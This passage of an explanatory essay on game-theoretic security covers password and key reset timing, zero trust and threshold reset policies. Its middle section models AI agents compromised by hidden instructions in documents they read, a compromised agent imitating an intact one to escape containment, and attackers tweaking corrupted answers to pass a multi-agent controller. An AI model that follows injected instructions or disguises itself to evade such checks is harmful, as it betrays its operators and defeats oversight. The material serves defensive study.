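| Cost of stealing the password | Average time between resets | Attacker's share of the time | Company's net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | About 290 days | 94% | $0.06 |
| $18 | About two months | 73% | $0.27 |
| $20 | 10 days | 0% | $0.30 |
| $30 | 15 days | 0% | $0.87 |

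The interval drops sharply between $18 and $20 because driving the thief out becomes worthwhile in that range. If passwords are easy to steal, though, the timing of resets matters little. At $4 a password, switching from fixed to random resets gains the company about 25 cents a day, while raising the thief's cost to $30 gains it another 81 cents. Bowers and colleagues also recommend monitoring for stolen passwords and requiring a second proof of identity, and by these figures such measures should come first.

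In its digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, NIST tells organisations not to require periodic password changes, but to force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. One reason is that people who must keep changing their passwords tend to choose weaker ones and alter them in predictable ways. The basic FlipIt game leaves this out, because every reset in it removes the attacker. In practice, a thief who knows an old password ending in 7 may need only one guess to find the new one. The 90-day rule is therefore bad under both the model and the guidance, but the case for random resets is weak if people choose the new passwords. Under NIST's rule, however, a thief who leaves no evidence can keep the account indefinitely.

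FlipIt suits cryptographic keys better, because software generates them at random and nobody has to remember them. In the paper's example, a company has 10,000 keys. An attack that steals all of them costs $10,000, and each key is worth $4 a year to the attacker, so the attacker needs three months to recover the cost. If the company replaces every key slightly more often than that, even an attacker who strikes right after each replacement loses money. This costs the company about $4 per key a year, compared with the $200 a year it would lose from a stolen key. If the attacker can't tell when replacements happen, replacing the keys every six months is enough.

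Defenders can replace keys less often when thefts might be detected. Suppose a cloud provider manages the keys and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing each theft. An attacker who steals all 10,000 keys goes unnoticed only 37 percent of the time, so the attack takes longer to become worthwhile and the company can wait 248 days between replacements.

The paper has no such calculations for the other two tasks. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware. Restoring one from a clean copy is much quicker than wiping a physical machine and reinstalling its software, but the copy may still contain the flaw that let the attacker in. In the audit game, the opponent is a cloud provider that may quietly deliver less than it promised. The provider sees every check, so Bowers and colleagues suggest making checks look like ordinary requests and using the results of earlier checks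 to decide when to run later ones.

Scheduled password changes and key replacement were already standard practice in 2012, and restoring virtual machines for security was becoming standard too. The paper calculates its recommended timings but doesn't test them in an organisation.

### Zero trust

In a traditional network, a firewall separates inside from outside, and anyone who gets inside meets few further checks. In a zero-trust architecture, location inside the network earns no standing trust. The system checks the user, device and application behind each request, wherever it comes from. (The name is a little misleading, since a system that grants a request does trust it, in the sense of acting on it.)

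Ge and Zhu (2023), in *Zero-Trust Cyber Resilience*, describe how zero trust contains an attacker who has stolen an employee's password. The attacker has to keep authenticating as the employee, can reach only what that employee needs for work, and cannot move beyond one segment of the network.

Organisations already use zero trust. According to *Towards 5G Zero Trusted Air Interface Architecture* (2022), most Google employees use the company's version, BeyondCorp, every day. There is less evidence of how well zero trust performs. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey of more than 200 publications that found few implementations with measured results. It also notes that NIST's zero-trust standard treats attackers who imitate normal behaviour as an open research question.

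Constant checking slows everyone down, so Ge and Zhu propose choosing strategically when to verify. Their *GAZETA* model follows a user who moves from machine to machine using the credentials stored on each. The system can't distinguish an employee from an attacker. At each step it can require another proof of identity, which delays an employee but may stop an attacker who has only the stored credentials. An attacker who doesn't reach the target before the credentials expire loses access. Ge and Zhu report that, of the methods they compared in simulations, this policy gave honest users the shortest access times and attackers the longest.

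### An access decision in full

Bento and Boccardo (2026), in *Jogos de Sinalização para Agentes de IA Comprometidos* ("Signalling Games for Compromised AI Agents"), study a request from an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools. The request passes the usual checks because the agent has valid credentials and permission for the operation. But the agent may have read a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and the probability p that it is compromised is 20 percent.

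The agent chooses to run in normal mode or in a restricted mode, for example with fewer tools or human approval for some actions. A detector then either raises an alert or doesn't, and the access system grants the request, contains it with limits, or denies it.

Let σ_C and σ_I be the probabilities that a compromised and an intact agent choose the observed mode, and β and α the probabilities that each sets off an alert in that mode. After an alert, the probability that the agent is compromised is

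μ = pσ_Cβ / [pσ_Cβ + (1 − p)σ_Iα].

If there is no alert, 1 − β and 1 − α replace β and α. Suppose both types choose normal mode, where β is 0.7 and α is 0.15. An alert then raises the probability of compromise from 20 to 54 percent, while the absence of an alert lowers it to 8 percent.

| Decision | Payoff if the agent is intact | Payoff if it is compromised | Best if the probability of compromise is |
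|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 1 | −4 | Below 9.6% |
| Contain | 0.65 | −0.7 | Between 9.6% and 70.2% |
| Deny | −1 | 0 | Above 70.2% |

The system should grant a request if the agent's trust score, the probability that it is intact, is at least 90.4 percent. In this example, the system grants requests that raise no alert and contains the rest, for an average payoff of 0.42. If it could only grant or deny, it would deny every request that raises an alert and average 0.32. Granting every request would average zero.

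The restricted mode could also work as a signal. If only intact agents accepted restrictions, the choice of mode would reveal the agent's type. A compromised agent in normal mode would then get blocked and lose r. By imitating an intact agent, it would gain whatever the attacker can still achieve under the restrictions, R, minus the loss c that the restrictions cause it. It therefore has no reason to imitate if

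c ≥ R + r.

A heavier penalty for getting blocked makes this condition harder to meet, because it gives compromised agents more reason to hide among intact ones. Bento and Boccardo tried 441 combinations of R and c. The types could separate in 190 of them when r was 0.1, but in only 91 when r was 0.4.

They also varied the cost and effectiveness of containment. In 38 percent of 9,261 settings, the option to contain improved the system's payoff for at least some beliefs, and the average gain was 0.033. They chose all of the input values for illustration, so the 38 percent is not an estimate of how often containment would help in practice. The model may understate the value of restrictions, because the system loses the full 4 when it grants a compromised agent's request, even in restricted mode.

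*To trust or not to trust* (2025) tests a system that scores how trustworthy the messages between AI agents are. On one set of questions, the system cut the success rate of one attack from 89.7 to 15.9 percent. It remained effective with three of four agents compromised, which would defeat a majority vote. This doesn't contradict the limit of one half for hostile sensors, because the system judges the messages themselves instead of only counting how many agents agree. The paper reports an experiment and doesn't model a game, so it doesn't give an equilibrium for an attacker who adapts to the scoring.

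*Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a game in which a controller commits to a rule for choosing among the agents' answers, and an attacker tries to get a corrupted answer chosen. The controller never chose an injected answer in the tests, but the trust score of its chosen answer averaged only 0.038 higher than that of the closest alternative. An attacker who learned the rule might need to change a corrupted answer only slightly to get it chosen.

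### Can anyone supply the numbers?

All of these models need inputs that few organisations can measure. Nobody has a reliable count of takeovers that go unnoticed, and attackers don't disclose their costs. One reply is that the receiver needs only enough information to tell whether a figure is above or below a threshold.

The clerk's problem shows how to test this. Suppose a share r of requests to change bank details are false. Paying a true request on time gains G, paying a false one loses L, and phoning the supplier costs V. Phoning is better than paying at once if rL is greater than V, and better than refusing if (1 − r)G is greater than V. The clerk can estimate each input, then vary one at a time until the best choice changes. The late charge and the loss below are the figures used earlier, and the $20 cost of a call is a guess.

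| Input | Estimate | Phoning is best if the true figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are false | 9% | Between 0.016% and 98% |
| Loss from a false request | $123,000 | Above about $220 |
| Late charge avoided | $1,000 | Above about $22 |
| Cost of a call | $20 | Below about $900 |
| Chance that the attacker also controls the phone line | 0% | Below about 8% |

Any one of the first four estimates could be wrong by a factor of 40 without changing the decision, as long as the others are right and no percentage exceeds 100. Attackers' reactions don't matter much either, because phoning remains the best choice unless fewer than one request in 6,000 is false. The clerk should therefore stop refining those estimates and find out how safe the phone line is. Refusing emailed changes would be better than phoning if an attacker could answer more than about 8 percent of the calls.

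Other decisions are more sensitive to the assumed prior probability of compromise, which is 20 percent in Bento and Boccardo's example. Granting requests when there is no alert is best only up to 23 percent, whereas containing requests after an alert is best anywhere from 2 to 34 percent. A small mistake near the 23 percent threshold does little harm, because the two options are almost equally good there. If the true probability were 25 percent, granting those requests would lower the average payoff by only about 0.02.

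Small errors matter more in thresholds for deterring an attacker. If a stolen key is worth $5 a year to the attacker instead of $4, replacing keys every three months no longer makes theft unprofitable. An attacker who can see the replacements may then hold the keys nearly all the time, and the company loses almost $200 per key. The obvious solution is to leave a wide margin by replacing keys more often. Monthly replacement costs $12 per key a year and deters any attacker who values a key at less than that.

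A defender can also plan for the worst case. Ge, Li and Zhu (2023), in *Scenario-Agnostic Zero-Trust Defense with Explainable Threshold Policy*, simulate an administrator who resets an account when its trust score falls below a threshold. The detector catches 90 percent of attackers and raises false alarms for 10 percent of honest users. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking over a clean account in each period, and an 80 percent chance of still controlling it in the next period if nobody resets it. One alert lowers the account's trust score from 95 to 68 percent. A second alert in the next period lowers it to 21 percent, but if there is no second alert, the score rises to 96 percent. Under mild assumptions, a threshold is the best kind of policy here. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) proves a similar result for a game in which the defender is unsure of the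 system's state.

Ge and colleagues compare a policy that adjusts its threshold after a few observations with one designed for the worst case. They base the usual mix of attackers on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

| Policy | Average cost with the usual mix of attackers | Average cost with the worst mix |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its threshold | 27.9 | 33.8 |
| Designed for the worst case | 32.1 | 32.5 |

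The worst-case policy costs 15 percent more in ordinary conditions and only 4 percent less in the worst ones, so it offers little protection for the added cost. The comparison also leaves out strategic attackers, since the simulated attackers follow fixed probabilities whatever the administrator does.

Some game models can work with vague inputs. Rass, König and Schauer (2017), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory*, design games that can use conflicting expert assessments and don't require knowledge of the attacker's incentives. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) mentions work by Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich in which the defender knows only a range for the attacker's payoffs and prepares for the worst case within it. It also notes that working systems for airport checkpoints, air marshals' schedules and coast guard patrols are based on game models. Organisations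 are evidently willing to act on a game whose payoffs are partly guesswork, although they use those systems to decide where to send guards, not whether to believe a message.
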